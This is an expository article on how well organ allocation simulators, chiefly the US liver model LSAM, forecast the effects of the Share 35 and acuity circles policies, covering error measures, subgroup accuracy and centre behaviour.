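# How well simulations run before a policy change predicted what happened: organ allocation, epidemics, traffic and AI testing

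## How an organ allocation simulator works and how to score its forecasts

An organ allocation simulator is a computer program that replays a past period of organ donation under different rules. Authorities in the United States, the United Kingdom and several other European countries use these programs to compare proposals before changing their allocation rules. Each run estimates how many candidates would have received a transplant, how many would have died waiting, and how far the organs would have travelled. Once new rules have been in effect for a while, anyone can compare the simulated results with the real ones. Epidemiologists and traffic planners can do the same with their models, as can companies that test an AI model in an artificial setting before release. Organ allocation is a good place to begin because it has written rules, a known date for each change, and a registry with records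 on every donor and candidate.

### Who decides, and why nobody runs a trial first

In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets allocation policy, overseen by the Department of Health and Human Services. A federal regulation known as the Final Rule requires policies to seek equity among patients, rest on sound medical judgement, make the best use of donated organs, avoid waste, and preserve the right to decline an offer (summarised in *A New Simulation Model for Kidney Transplantation in the United States*, Sandıkçı, Tunç and Tanrıöver, 2019). Specialist committees draft proposals for each organ, and the OPTN's board adopts them.

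A separate contractor, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), builds and runs the simulators. In June 2018, for instance, the board told the liver committee to stop allocating livers by donation service area (DSA), the local territory of one organ procurement organisation, or by the larger region. In *Liver Circle-Based Allocation*, Schladt, Heimbach and colleagues modelled two replacements at the committee's request and compared them with the existing policy and with another that the board had approved six months earlier.

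*Background and Methodology in Simulation Analysis* (Weaver and Pyke, 2023), SRTR's account of its own methods, states that experimenting with new allocation rules is not an option. The obvious reason is scarcity. In 2001, 1,970 people in the United States died waiting for a liver, while surgeons transplanted 4,663 livers from deceased donors, according to *Simulating the Allocation of Organs for Transplantation* (Thompson, Waisanen and colleagues, 2004). Every liver that a trial rule sent to one patient would be unavailable to another. A pilot in one part of the country would also affect its neighbours, because organs cross local borders, so areas outside the pilot would make a poor comparison.

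The OPTN uses simulators to model organ allocation. The Pritsker Corporation built the first full US simulator, a liver model, in 1995 with the United Network for Organ Sharing, the non-profit that administered the OPTN. SRTR began work on its own family of simulated allocation models (SAMs) in February 2001 and had a liver prototype by June. LSAM covers livers, KPSAM covers kidneys and pancreases, and TSAM covers hearts and lungs. SRTR has since written a more general program, OASim, but so far supplies policy and model files for it only for kidneys.

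### Inside a simulated allocation model

A study begins when an OPTN committee votes to request one. *SRTR Simulation Study Process Overview* (Pyke, Weaver and Wood, 2024) describes the usual design, which has one simulation for each proposed policy and one of a historical period as a baseline. Each simulation has ten separate runs that cover at least a year of allocation. The whole process takes several weeks to several months.

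The program first loads the waiting list as it stood on the start date. It then processes three kinds of events in chronological order: new candidates, new organs, and changes in each candidate's medical condition. Nearly all of this data comes from the registry, but the registry can't show how a transplanted patient's illness would have progressed without the transplant. The simulation needs that history because it may give the patient's organ to someone else. Analysts therefore copy the later history of a similar patient who was still waiting. *A discrete event simulator for policy evaluation in deceased-donor liver allocation* (De Ferrante, de Rosner-Van Rosmalen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for the eight-country network Eurotransplant that selects this similar patient at random from a pool with a similar risk of dying within 90 days. The selection is repeated to produce several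 possible futures for each patient.

When an organ arrives, the program carries out a match run. It screens out candidates who cannot take the organ (wrong blood type, donor too old or too heavy for the limits on the candidate's file) and sorts the rest by the allocation rules. Then it goes down the list making offers. Whether a candidate accepts depends on a submodel, a statistical component that analysts have fitted to past decisions. For each offer it gives a probability of acceptance

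p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

where the x's are characteristics of the donor and the candidate, and the b's are weights estimated from the historical record. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number falls below p, the candidate accepts; otherwise the offer passes to the next name.

The program records non-use, meaning that an organ was recovered but not transplanted, when every candidate has declined the organ or the number of offers reaches a ceiling. The ceiling is mainly a tuning parameter. Pyke, Weaver and colleagues (2018), in *Update and Validation of LSAM*, tried several values and kept 225 offers because it gave the rate of non-use closest to the real one. In their data, half of all accepted livers were accepted by the fourth offer.

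A candidate who accepts an organ leaves the list. Another submodel draws the time until the new organ fails, after which the patient may die or rejoin the list. Candidates who get no organ follow their scripted histories, which for some end in death. At the end of the period, the program counts transplants, deaths and unused organs, and the analysts rerun the simulation with the arrivals in a different order.

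SRTR's *Simulated Allocation Models* page explains that analysts average repeated runs because acceptance and survival both involve chance. The number ten comes from Thompson and colleagues, who stopped there in 2004 because the runs took so long. Fifteen years later, Sandıkçı and colleagues still needed almost 21 hours to simulate one year ten times in KPSAM. Averaging reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct a mistake that all ten runs share.

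Donors, new candidates and the course of each illness without a transplant all come from the input files, so changing the allocation rules does not affect them. The rules change the order of the waiting list, which affects who receives which organ, who dies waiting and how far organs travel. In LSAM's first study, which replayed 1999, the old and proposed rules both led to an average of 4,479 transplanted livers and 309 discarded ones, and only the recipients differed.

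Simulated acceptance responds only partly to a rule change. If a new rule sends a kidney to a more distant candidate, the probability of acceptance changes because geography is among the predictors, but the predictors' weights stay the same. The program therefore doesn't model a surgeon who becomes choosier once better organs start to arrive. SRTR's *Kidney-Pancreas Simulated Allocation Model Version 2015 User's Guide* (2015) warns of this limitation. It adds that KPSAM treats all transplant centres as if they accepted organs in the same way, and that it leaves out gradual trends in donors and candidates.

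### A counterfactual or a forecast?

SRTR's staff object to the word "forecast". In *Principles for simulating the organ allocation system* (2024), Wood, Weaver and colleagues argue that a run estimates what would have happened in a past period under a different policy. They vary only the policy because nobody can reliably predict new technology, the mix of donors and patients, or how centres will respond to offers, and because changing several things together makes it hard to tell which of them produced the result. They wrote the editorial in reply to researchers who had altered LSAM's inputs to resemble more recent years. Its charts support their caution, showing that between 2016 and 2024 the liver waiting list changed in size and a growing share of livers came from donation after circulatory death (DCD), in which doctors recover organs after the donor's heart has stopped. Weaver and Pyke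 add that analysts have often read SAM results only for the direction of a policy's effect, and that they compared one simulated policy with another, never with the historical record.

That is what the program computes, but committees use its output to choose rules for future years, not for 2021. *KIPA2024_01 Simulation Analysis Report* (Weaver, Wood and Pyke, 2024) lists the questions that the kidney and pancreas committees wanted simulation to answer, phrased in the present tense: how do the proposed policies affect non-use, do children keep their high level of access, and how far do organs travel? Thompson and colleagues presented LSAM as a way to predict the likely effects of alternative policies. Sandıkçı and colleagues quote staff of the United Network for Organ Sharing who credited the 1995 liver model with helping to select policies that saved lives.

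A committee that uses a simulation of what would have happened to predict what will happen has to assume that the difference between two simulated policies will carry over to the coming years, even if the levels do not. That assumption may be reasonable, and it can be tested once the new policy is in force. The test is fair even if the program did exactly what its makers promised, because a miss means that the committee had a poor guide, not necessarily that SRTR made a mistake.

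### Level error and effect error

Write S for a simulated value and O for an observed one. The *level error* is the gap under a single policy:

level error = S(policy) − O(policy)

The *effect error* is the gap between the simulated change and the observed change:

effect error = [S(new) − S(old)] − [O(new) − O(old)]

Take deaths per 100 waitlist-years, which is the number of deaths divided by the total years that candidates spent waiting, times 100. With invented numbers:

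| Deaths per 100 waitlist-years | Old rules | New rules | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 15 | 12 | −3 |
| Observed | 12 | 11 | −1 |
| Error | +3 | +1 | −2 |

The level error is +3 under the old rules and +1 under the new rules. The effect error is −2, because the simulated fall was three times the real one. The effect error always equals the level error under the new rules minus the level error under the old rules, so a constant bias cancels out. A simulator that always shows three deaths too many can therefore forecast the change exactly. A simulator that reproduces past deaths exactly can still get the change badly wrong if its error under the new rules is large.

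Many simulators have only passed a test of how well they reproduce the past under the rules that applied at the time. De Ferrante and colleagues ran their liver model 200 times over the years 2016 to 2019 under the actual rules. They called an outcome well calibrated if the real figure fell within the middle 95% of the runs. Total deaths on the waiting list passed, averaging 1,636 in the simulation against 1,686 in reality. But Eurotransplant's liver rules have changed little since December 2006, so the test measured level error under one policy and included no policy change from which to compute an effect error. The team then used the model to compare ways of limiting the extra priority that Belgium grants to certain patients. In the simulation, the most restrictive option avoided 12 deaths over four years among candidates without that priority. The validation gives a Belgian committee no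 basis for judging how accurate that estimate is.

The US record is similar. The 2018 LSAM update replayed July 2013 to June 2016 and compared simulated with observed results across DSAs, where a perfect match would give a slope of 1. Transplant counts came out at 1.02. The fit was weaker for the median MELD score at transplant, with slopes of 0.73 and 0.64 depending on whether the analysts grouped livers by place of transplant or place of recovery. (MELD, the Model for End-stage Liver Disease, is a score from blood tests that estimates a patient's risk of dying within three months.)

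For kidneys, Weaver and colleagues compared nine sets of submodels and chose the one whose results looked closest to the historical record. They planned to hold back a fifth of the donors for this comparison, which guards against choosing a model that has merely memorised its data, though the donors held back come from the same years as the rest. No set reproduced the pancreas record well, and the analysts advised the pancreas committee to use methods other than simulation. That advice seems right, because a program that cannot reproduce a known period deserves little trust when it forecasts an unknown one. Passing the test is weaker evidence for a program than failing is against it, particularly if someone has tuned the program to the known period.

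### Direction, size and subgroups

A simulator can be right about one aspect of a change and wrong about another, so its forecasts need more than one score. Direction is the easiest to get right. Committees usually propose a rule in order to move some figure, the simulator applies the rule mechanically, and the figure moves. The size of the change is harder to predict. In *The Role of Modeling in Proposed Organ Allocation Policy Changes*, a talk he gave as president of the OPTN, Mulligan named three goals: more transplants, equal access, and fewer deaths on the waiting list. A committee that must give up some of one to gain some of another needs to know the size of each change as well as its direction.

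Totals can also look accurate because errors in different groups cancel. The Eurotransplant replay produced 27% too few deaths among patients with the highest-priority statuses and 12% too many among the least sick. The independent kidney model of Sandıkçı and colleagues matched the yearly number of adult transplants to within 4%, but it predicted about 13% too few transplants for patients aged 65 to 74 and 22% too few for those aged 75 and over. If a policy is meant to help children, or people whose blood type makes them hard to match, the score that matters is the one for that group.

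A simulator's error should also be compared with that of a simple forecast. The usual *naive forecast* is that the figure will stay the same as last year's. In the invented example, it predicts a change of 0 where the real change was −1, an effect error of +1. The simulator's effect error was −2, so it predicted the direction correctly but missed the size of the change by more than the naive forecast did. Where a figure has been rising or falling for years, the fairer naive forecast is that the trend will continue.

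In LSAM's first use, in September 2001, Thompson and colleagues compared the existing liver rules, which sorted chronic patients into broad classes of urgency and then largely by waiting time, with a hypothetical rule that ranked them by MELD. Deaths on the simulated waiting list fell from 1,879 to 1,691, or 10%. The OPTN introduced a MELD policy on 27 February 2002, and over the next six months waitlist deaths fell by 23%, after adjustment for the size of the list. LSAM predicted the direction of the change correctly but less than half its size. Its error was 13 percentage points, compared with 23 for a forecast of no change. LSAM's replay of 1999 had also produced 4% more waitlist deaths than actually occurred.

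This comparison deserves limited weight because the simulated rule differed in its details from the real one, the simulation used patients from 1999, and the 23% comes from a preliminary count in a press release. Thompson and colleagues warned against an exact comparison.

Still, the runs came before the policy, so the 10% is an *advance forecast*, a prediction fixed before anyone knew the outcome. The account was published two years after the change, and a public report dated before the change would be stronger proof. Re-running the model after the event is useful for finding out why a forecast failed, but a re-run should not count as a success, because by then the analysts know the outcome and can adjust many settings, such as the ceiling on offers, to match it.

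The observed change from before to after a policy also includes the effects of anything else that changed in the same months. Suppose, in the invented example, that a better drug would have cut the death rate from 12 to 10 per 100 waitlist-years under the old rules. The observed rate of 11 then means that the policy *added* one death per 100 waitlist-years. The simulator's forecast of −3 was in the wrong direction, and its error against the true effect was −4. Researchers try to isolate the policy's effect by using a comparison group that the change did not touch or by projecting the earlier trend forward, and each method relies on its own assumption. A SAM's forecast should be scored against the true effect, because the policy is the only thing that differs between its runs.

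### Where the errors come from

*Input drift* is the growing mismatch between the donors and candidates in the input files and the real ones. It is the easiest fault to test for, because analysts can rerun the simulator with data on the donors and candidates who arrived after the policy change and see whether the forecast error shrinks. Thompson and colleagues proposed this test for the MELD policy.

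A new input file cannot account for a *behavioural response*, in which people act differently because the rules have changed. For example, centres may accept organs they used to refuse, or list patients earlier. De Ferrante and colleagues say that they leave out such adaptation. Weaver and Pyke suggest partly addressing it for travel by running one acceptance model that strongly favours nearby organs and another that does not, with the historical model in the middle. This gives a range of results, but someone still has to guess how far apart the extremes should be.

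A poor submodel can make a forecast inaccurate even if nobody changes their behaviour. The 2018 version of LSAM used one national average for offer acceptance, so it could not show differences in how readily centres accept offers.

A simulator can also contain *coding mistakes*. Modellers call checking for these verification, while validation checks whether the results are close enough to reality for the question being asked. For the Eurotransplant model, de Ferrante and colleagues confirmed that their program ranked candidates in exactly the same order as the match lists of 500 real donors. At SRTR, a second team member reviews all code before use. Such checks are necessary but can miss mistakes, such as a blood type error in the modelling behind the 2023 US lung allocation rules.

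The last case is the *outcome nobody modelled*. SRTR's simulators take recovered organs as given, so they cannot show whether a policy leads procurement teams to recover more or fewer of them. The choice of inputs can also exclude an outcome. SRTR's 2023 kidney and pancreas study included only donors with an organ that surgeons had transplanted, so it could not show how the proposed rules might affect non-use.

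## US livers: Share 35 in 2013 and acuity circles in 2020

The MELD policy of 2002 set the order in which patients within an area were offered a liver, but not how far a liver should travel to reach a sicker patient. The OPTN changed the rules on distance on 18 June 2013, with a policy called Share 35, and again on 4 February 2020, with acuity circles. SRTR ran LSAM before both decisions, so we can compare two forecasts with what happened.

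### Who gets the first offer

MELD scores run from 6 to 40, with higher scores for sicker patients. Children under 12 have a separate score, PELD, which the rules treat in much the same way. Blood tests understate the need of some patients, notably those with liver cancer, so these patients can receive exception points. OPTN/UNOS (2017), a proposal from the network and the non-profit that ran it, therefore separates the "calculated MELD", which is based on laboratory results, from the "allocation MELD", which sets a patient's place in the queue. The most urgent patients, such as those with sudden liver failure, have Status 1A or 1B and come before everyone with a score.

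Before Share 35, a liver that no Status 1 patient took went first to candidates in the same DSA with a score of at least 15, then to the rest of the region, one of eleven in the country. A patient with a score of 38 in the next DSA got an offer only after every local patient with 15 or more had declined. The liver committee reported in OPTN's *Proposal for Regional Distribution of Livers for Critically Ill Candidates* that 33.7% of candidates who joined the list with a score of 35 or more died within a year, compared with 17.4% of those who joined with 15 to 34. Share 35 moved everyone in the region with a score of 35 or more ahead of local candidates below 35. Local patients still came first at equal scores.

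Acuity circles removed DSAs and regions from liver allocation. *The Effect of Acuity Circles on Deceased Donor Transplant and Offer Rates* (Wey, Noreen and colleagues, 2021) describes the order of offers for most donors. After Status 1 patients, offers go to patients with scores of 37 or more, first within 150 nautical miles of the donor hospital, then within 250, then within 500. If all of them decline, offers go through the same three distances for scores of 33 to 36, then 29 to 32, then 15 to 28. Livers from DCD donors are kept closer to the donor hospital. For other livers, a patient with a score of 29 who is 450 miles away now comes before a patient with a score of 28 in the donor's own city.

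### The forecast for Share 35

In 2011, SRTR's LSAM runs predicted that Share 35 would result in 32 fewer deaths a year, 22 of them on the waiting list. The committee was also proposing national Share 15, which would extend the existing regional priority for patients with scores of 15 or more to the whole country. With both policies, LSAM predicted 70 to 80 fewer deaths. SRTR later listed both under June 2013, so the larger figure is the fairer one to check against what happened.

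*Early Changes in Liver Distribution Following Implementation of Share 35* (Massie, Chow and colleagues, 2015) compared the twelve months before and after the change. Deaths on the adult waiting list, counting patients who left it because they had become too sick, fell from 2,804 to 2,700. Three things weaken the apparent match between this fall of 104 and the forecast.

The forecast of 70 to 80 included deaths after transplant, which the count of 104 leaves out. Two yearly counts of about 2,700 will also typically differ by around 74 (the square root of their sum) by chance alone, so one year of data could neither confirm nor refute a forecast of 32 deaths, or of 75. The supply of livers from adult donors also grew, from 5,894 in the first year to 6,211 in the second, including those that went unused. Had the rate of non-use stayed at 10.9%, the extra supply alone would have produced about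 280 of the 351 additional transplants. LSAM could not have forecast those 280 because its donors were fixed.

The pattern within the waiting list is better evidence of Share 35's effect. Massie and colleagues found that, after adjustment, mortality fell by 30% among patients who started the period with scores above 30, with no clear change among the rest. Share 35 would produce this difference between the groups, which a larger supply of livers alone would not.

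### SRTR's own test

In *Liver Simulated Allocation Modeling*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2018) compared LSAM's projections for the year before and the year after Share 35 with the actual figures for organs recovered, sharing between areas, transplant rates and deaths per 100 waitlist-years. LSAM correctly projected the direction of each change, with more livers accepted, fewer discarded, more sharing, higher transplant rates and lower death rates. But it projected too few transplants and too many deaths, and it overestimated the magnitude of sharing.

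Largely the same team had presented an earlier comparison, with figures. Pyke, Schladt and colleagues (2015), in *Historical Comparison of Projected and Observed Liver Transplants*, simulated a year under each set of rules:

| Outcome | Simulated, old to new rules | Observed, before to after | Effect error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livers recovered but not transplanted | 9.3% to 8.9% | 10.1% to 9.5% | +0.2 points |
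| Livers shared within the region | 28.6% to 33.5% | 20.4% to 31.8% | −6.5 points |
| Transplants per 100 patient-years, MELD 35+ | 862 to 1,258 | 1,085 to 1,478 | +3 |
| Deaths per 100 waitlist-years, MELD 35+ | 105 to 100 | 157 to 143 | +9 |

(The rates in the last two rows can exceed 100 because patients this sick spend only days or weeks on the list, so it takes many of them to make up a year of waiting.)

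LSAM was more accurate than a forecast of no change on all four measures. In the third row, a constant bias cancelled out. The simulated transplant rate was about 220 too low under both sets of rules, so the simulated rise of 396 was almost the same as the real rise of 393. The match was less close in percentage terms, with a simulated rise of 46% and a real rise of 36%.

Goel and colleagues write that LSAM overestimated the magnitude of sharing, which is easy to misread as a claim about growth. In the 2015 figures, LSAM's level of regional sharing was too high under both sets of rules, but it predicted less than half the real growth, 4.9 points against 11.4. The two reports also seem to disagree about deaths, since LSAM predicted too many overall in the 2018 report and too few among the sickest patients in the 2015 report. Both can be true if LSAM overcounted deaths among patients with lower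 scores. The two teams may also have used different versions of the program.

Neither study tested the forecast that the committee saw. Pyke and colleagues used LSAM 2014, a version that did not exist when the committee chose Share 35. Goel and colleagues very probably used a later run too, because their simulated donors and patients closely resembled those of the years on either side of the change. The 2011 proposal mainly covered deaths avoided, the share of livers leaving their area and the distance travelled, so it contained little that could be compared with the transplant and death rates in the two studies. The studies are therefore evidence that LSAM's results tend to move in the right direction when the rules change, but weaker evidence about the advice that SRTR gave in advance. Both teams also included people who build and maintain LSAM.

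*Heterogeneous donor circles for fair liver transplant allocation* suggests one reason why simulated sharing grew so little. LSAM's acceptance submodel was fitted to data from years with little sharing, when distance was closely associated with refusal. Massie and colleagues show how that link could arise. Before Share 35, local centres had often turned down the livers that travelled. The best tenth of livers, by donor risk, had an 18% chance of leaving their DSA, and the worst tenth had a 30% chance. A year later the figures were 36% and 32%. In a submodel fitted to the old offers, distance itself could easily appear to be the reason for refusal. This would explain the weak growth, but not why LSAM simulated too much sharing under the old rules.

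Centres also changed their behaviour. Wey and colleagues cite an earlier finding that acceptance rates for patients with high scores fell after Share 35. LSAM cannot show this change because its acceptance weights are fixed.

### The forecast for acuity circles

Weaver, Schladt and colleagues (2018) delivered their 320-page report, *Data Request on Circle Based Allocation*, on 24 September 2018, one day before the liver committee met and sixteen months before acuity circles took effect. They simulated six sets of rules ten times each, using data on patients and donors from July 2013 to June 2016.

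The committee cared most about how much areas differed in how sick patients had to be to get a liver. Analysts measure this as the variance across DSAs in recipients' median allocation score. When the variance is high, a patient in one place might get a liver at a score of 24, while a similar patient elsewhere must deteriorate to 33. In LSAM, acuity circles cut the variance from 9.97 to 4.33, which lowered the standard deviation from 3.2 points to 2.1.

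The main alternative was a broader two-circle plan, which OPTN/UNOS (2018) put out for public comment that October. It would have split patients into fewer urgency bands and kept more livers near the donor. For this plan, LSAM predicted a variance of about 6.5 to 6.7, depending on the score at which wider sharing began, and 1,423 to 1,433 waitlist deaths, compared with 1,341 deaths for acuity circles and 1,455 under the existing rules. The drawback of acuity circles was more travel, with the share of livers going by air rising from 51% to 71%. The predicted changes in variance and deaths had the same direction under every option, so a forecast of direction alone would not have helped anyone choose between them. The board voted for acuity circles in December 2018.

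The table compares the main forecasts with what happened. The simulated counts cover about one year, judging by the rates in the same report. All the observed figures except the variance come from *18 Month Review of Liver Acuity Circles Allocation* (Foutz, Noreen and colleagues, 2022), which compared the eighteen months before the change with the eighteen months after it.

| Outcome | LSAM, old to new rules | Observed |
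|---|---|---|
| Variance between DSAs in median score at transplant | 9.97 to 4.33 | 14.7 to 11.5 |
| Median score at transplant | 29 to 31 | 28 to 28 (adults) |
| Transplants | 6,651 to 6,594 | 570 more (adults, liver only) |
| Waitlist deaths | 1,455 to 1,341 | 121 fewer (adults, including those too sick) |
| Travel | median 88.5 to 183.5 miles | further, above all for the most urgent |

The variance, which the policy was meant to reduce, fell by 57% in the LSAM simulation and by 22% in OPTN monitoring of the first two years, but the observed fall was not statistically significant. A count after six months had found no fall. If the variance did fall, LSAM predicted the direction correctly but overestimated the size of the reduction.

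Part of the reason may be that LSAM uses a national average for offer acceptance, which, as Pyke and colleagues noted in 2018, leaves out differences between centres. Circles can even out the supply of livers, but they don't change how readily each centre accepts offers. If LSAM contains only the variation that circles can remove, it will start with too little variance and then remove too much of it, and both errors appear in the table. The simulation covers 2013 to 2016 and the record covers 2018 to 2022, so some of the gap in starting variance may be real change.

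Wey and colleagues also suspect that acceptance practices contributed, and they suggest two other reasons. Patients with scores of 29 or more made up only 13% of the waiting list and about half of recipients, which may have been too few to shift many medians. Centres may also have needed more than a year to adjust.

LSAM predicted that adults' median score at transplant would rise by two points, but it did not change. The most likely reason is a larger supply of livers. There were 570 more adult transplants, so livers could go to candidates further down the list. Many of the extra livers came from DCD donors, and the new rules offer those livers nearby first. Among recipients with scores of 15 to 28, the share who received DCD livers rose from 13% to 19%. In May 2019, a national board also took over granting exception points, partly to lower the priority of patients with liver cancer. This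 could have shifted the median score too, and LSAM's baseline used the older exception rules.

The fall in deaths is harder to interpret. Foutz and colleagues' 121 fewer removals come to about 80 a year, in the same range as LSAM's 114. But in the LSAM forecast, deaths fell because livers went to sicker people, even with slightly fewer transplants. In reality the number of transplants rose, which would have reduced deaths under the old rules too. *Acuity circles allocation policy impact on waitlist mortality* (2023) reports no national change in waitlist mortality and wide differences between states. The evidence therefore doesn't contradict the forecast of fewer deaths, but it gives little support to the idea that acuity circles caused the fall.

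LSAM predicted the effects of distance better. It predicted longer journeys and almost no change in deaths after transplant (686 and 687). More livers came from 250 to 500 nautical miles away for the most urgent patients, but the median time a liver spent on ice rose by only 11 minutes for adults. One-year survival fell slightly, from 94% to 93%, a change unlikely to be due to chance alone.

### A comparison group inside a pandemic

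The United States declared a national emergency over COVID-19 on 13 March 2020, 38 days after acuity circles began. Some centres paused transplants or stopped adding patients to their waiting lists, and candidates could now also die of COVID-19.

To separate these effects from the policy's, Wey and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. They compared the change in transplant rates among patients with high scores with the change over the same two years in a comparison group with scores of 15 to 28. This removes the pandemic's effect if it was the same in both groups. Relative to the comparison group, the transplant rate rose by a factor of 3.3 for patients with scores of 29 to 32 (95% interval 2.3 to 4.7) and 2.5 for those with 33 to 36. For patients with 37 or more, whom Share 35 had already favoured, the factor was 1.4. LSAM had forecast higher transplant rates for patients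 with scores of 32 and above, so it again predicted the direction correctly.

These ratios overstate the benefit because the policy also reduced the comparison group's access to livers. A liver that goes to a patient with a score of 30 is one that a patient with a score of 20 doesn't get. Patients with scores of 15 to 28 received 32% of the offers in the top ten places of match runs before the change and 22% after it. Each ratio combines one group's gain with the other's loss, so it shows that priority moved towards sicker patients, but not how many more transplants they received or whether fewer people died.

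To check whether the pandemic had affected the results, the team repeated the analysis using only the 38 days before the emergency. The estimates were similar, with wider margins of error, which is reassuring about transplant rates. The check can't show whether the pandemic distorted the comparisons of deaths or of variance between areas, because those need many months of data and the virus reached different parts of the country at different times.

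The study also measured geographic inequality differently from the committee, using the median ratio of the higher transplant rate to the lower across all pairs of DSAs. This ratio fell from 1.79 to 1.63, so moving from a slower area to a faster one still typically raised a patient's transplant rate by about 60%. The ratio rose for some groups, including patients with liver cancer exceptions (1.40 to 1.53) and those with scores of 33 to 36 (1.72 to 2.00).

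For patients with scores of 29 to 32, the rate of top-ten offers grew 5.3-fold relative to the comparison group, compared with 3.3-fold for transplants. Wey and colleagues suggest that centres may have become choosier, as they had after Share 35, which would mean that LSAM failed to predict the same behavioural response both times.

### Losing livers and losing lives

Before the policy took effect, surgeons in areas that stood to lose livers had attacked the forecast. Lynch, Ross and Karp (2019), in *Paradoxical Liver Simulated Allocation Model (LSAM) Projections for Changes to Waitlist Mortality*, ran LSAM and sorted DSAs by their simulated gains and losses. In the simulation, the 26 DSAs that lost at least a tenth of their transplants lost 807 livers in total, or 29%, and had only 10 more deaths. The 11 DSAs that gained at least a tenth received 605 more livers and had 121 fewer deaths.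 (The abstract omits the word "fewer", but reading it that way gives a net fall of 111, close to the national fall of 114 in SRTR's report.) They found it paradoxical that the simulation produced one extra death for every 81 livers lost but avoided one death for every 5 gained.

The policy was meant to produce some asymmetry, because MELD ranks patients by short-term risk. If a liver goes to a patient who would die within weeks instead of one who could wait a year, the area that gives it up loses little in the short run.

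But the size of the gap is suspicious. For every liver an area loses, one more patient must keep waiting, leave the list for another reason, or die. LSAM's figures imply that nearly 800 of these patients did not die during the simulated period. In the OPTN's own statistics from 2011, candidates with scores of 15 to 34 had a one-year death rate of 17.4%. At that rate, about 140 of 807 people would die. This estimate is crude because many of the lost livers would have gone to patients with cancer exceptions, whom the 17.4% excludes and whose short-term risk may be lower, but it is still far above 10. A simulation that stops after a year or so also misses later deaths among patients still waiting when it ends.

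Lynch and colleagues reported that, at the same MELD score, patients in some of the areas that stood to lose livers were more likely to die within 90 days or a year than patients elsewhere. This held for 31 of 35 scores. A rule that treats equal scores as equal need would therefore underestimate the harm in those areas.

Later evidence supports half of the objection. Bekki and colleagues (2023) found that 18 of the 25 centres whose volume grew were in states with large populations. Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where one of Lynch's co-authors worked, reported in 2024 on a study that found fewer transplants and higher costs, particularly at centres in lower-income states. So livers moved as LSAM predicted and its critics expected. A matching rise in deaths is harder to find, partly because some of the centres that lost livers began to use more DCD donors. *Acuity circles allocation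 policy impact on waitlist mortality* describes this as a response to "evolutionary pressure". LSAM could not have predicted this change, which would have reduced the harm that Lynch and colleagues feared.

The clearest sign of a geographic disadvantage is among the sickest patients. In *US Population Size and Outcomes of Adults on Liver Transplant Waiting Lists*, Tanaka, Wehby and colleagues (2025) followed 8,156 adults who joined the list with scores of 37 or more between June 2013 and May 2023. They divided transplant centres into three groups by the number of people living within 150 nautical miles, the radius of the first round of offers for such patients. A circle of that size covers the whole mid-Atlantic region around Philadelphia, but mostly thinly populated land around Salt Lake City.

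Under Share 35, 20.8% of these patients at centres in the least populated areas died or became too sick for a transplant within 30 days, slightly less than the 22.2% at centres in the most populated areas. Under acuity circles, the rate fell to 16.5% in the least populated areas and to 12.1% in the middle group. After adjustment, the odds of either outcome were 1.7 times as high in the least populated areas as in the middle group. Patients in the least populated areas did better than before, but they now did worse than patients everywhere else. The team found no such gap for patients with sudden liver failure, whose first circle has a radius of 500 miles.

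Lynch and colleagues' argument centres on other patients, who had lower scores and more to lose. The finding still shows a gap in how SRTR reported its forecast. Schladt and colleagues reported no differential effect by urbanicity, meaning whether patients came from a city, a small town or the countryside. Urbanicity doesn't measure how many potential donors live near the hospital where a patient is listed, since a patient from a city can be listed at a centre surrounded by sparsely populated land. LSAM already held the locations of donors and hospitals, so analysts could have sorted its results by the population within each circle.

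### Offers to children

The forecast for children depended on a submodel that contained little information about them. *Liver Simulated Allocation Model Does Not Accurately Predict Organ Offer Decisions* (Wood, Mogul and colleagues, 2021) compared LSAM's predictions with centres' decisions on the real offers from July 2013 to June 2016, about 39,000 to children and 894,000 to adults.

The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen accepted offer a higher chance of acceptance than a randomly chosen declined one. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Excluding patients with Status 1A, the most urgent category, LSAM scored about 0.9 for adults and teenagers, 0.807 for children aged 2 to 11 and 0.781 for those under 2. It scored 0.618 for infants with Status 1A.

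This may be because adults supplied the overwhelming majority of the examples from which a common model learns. Acceptance rates also differed, with centres accepting 2.9% of offers to children outside Status 1A and 1.8% of offers to adults. An infant needs a small liver or part of a larger one, and surgeons judge such offers by different standards. AUC measures only how well a model ranks offers, so a model with a good score can still predict too many or too few acceptances overall.

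Yet LSAM correctly predicted the direction of change for children as a group. Weaver and colleagues' 2018 report forecast that children, unlike adults, would receive livers at lower scores than before, and their median score at transplant fell from 35 to 30. Foutz and colleagues attribute this mainly to more transplants for 12- to 17-year-olds with scores below 29. LSAM predicted offers for that age group about as well as it did for adults, so the result is not evidence that its forecasts for infants were sound.

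### Changing the inputs

Varying supply and behaviour in the simulator could reduce the errors they cause, and Blandon, Karp and colleagues (2024) tried this with the 2019 version of LSAM in *Assessing LSAM's ability to account for changes in organ donation*. They noted that LSAM tends to predict the direction of changes in transplants and unused organs correctly but overestimate their size, and they attributed the overestimates to holding donation and centre behaviour constant. They simulated a year with the default settings, then raised the rate at which donors arrived, and separately changed how centres responded to offers.

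More donors meant more transplants, fewer deaths and much shorter journeys for livers. Changes in acceptance also had the expected effects, but these were much smaller. This strengthens the suspicion that growth in donation reduced deaths more than acuity circles did.

*Principles for simulating the organ allocation system*, the editorial that SRTR staff and colleagues wrote in reply, objected to how the team had made these changes. Blandon and colleagues had added donors but had not made them older or more often DCD, although real donors had become both, and they had left the waiting list as it was in 2013 to 2016. They had also adjusted the weights in the acceptance submodel by hand, so that centres were more likely to accept DCD and nearby livers and less likely to accept early offers, without justifying the size of the adjustments. SRTR staff and their colleagues would instead fit a new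 acceptance submodel to recent decisions, check it against how acceptance had changed after recent policies, and only then change the allocation rules.

The criticism of the method is fair. If someone picks the size of a behavioural change by hand, that choice determines the size of the simulated effect, so the finding that supply matters more than behaviour may partly reflect how much the team chose to change each one. But SRTR's preferred approach has a weakness that the editorial doesn't mention. A committee that chooses a policy for 2020 using patients from 2013 to 2016 also assumes that neither supply nor behaviour will change, and both had changed after Share 35. Simulating a range of plausible donor numbers, with donors of realistic age and type, would have shown the committee that the median score might not rise.

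The two sides' proposals are also compatible. For acuity circles, a rerun with the donors and candidates of 2020 and 2021 would show the effect of input drift, and an acceptance submodel fitted to those years would show the effect of centres' behaviour. Capturing differences between centres would require a separate term, like the one SRTR has since added to the acceptance submodel in its newer kidney simulator.

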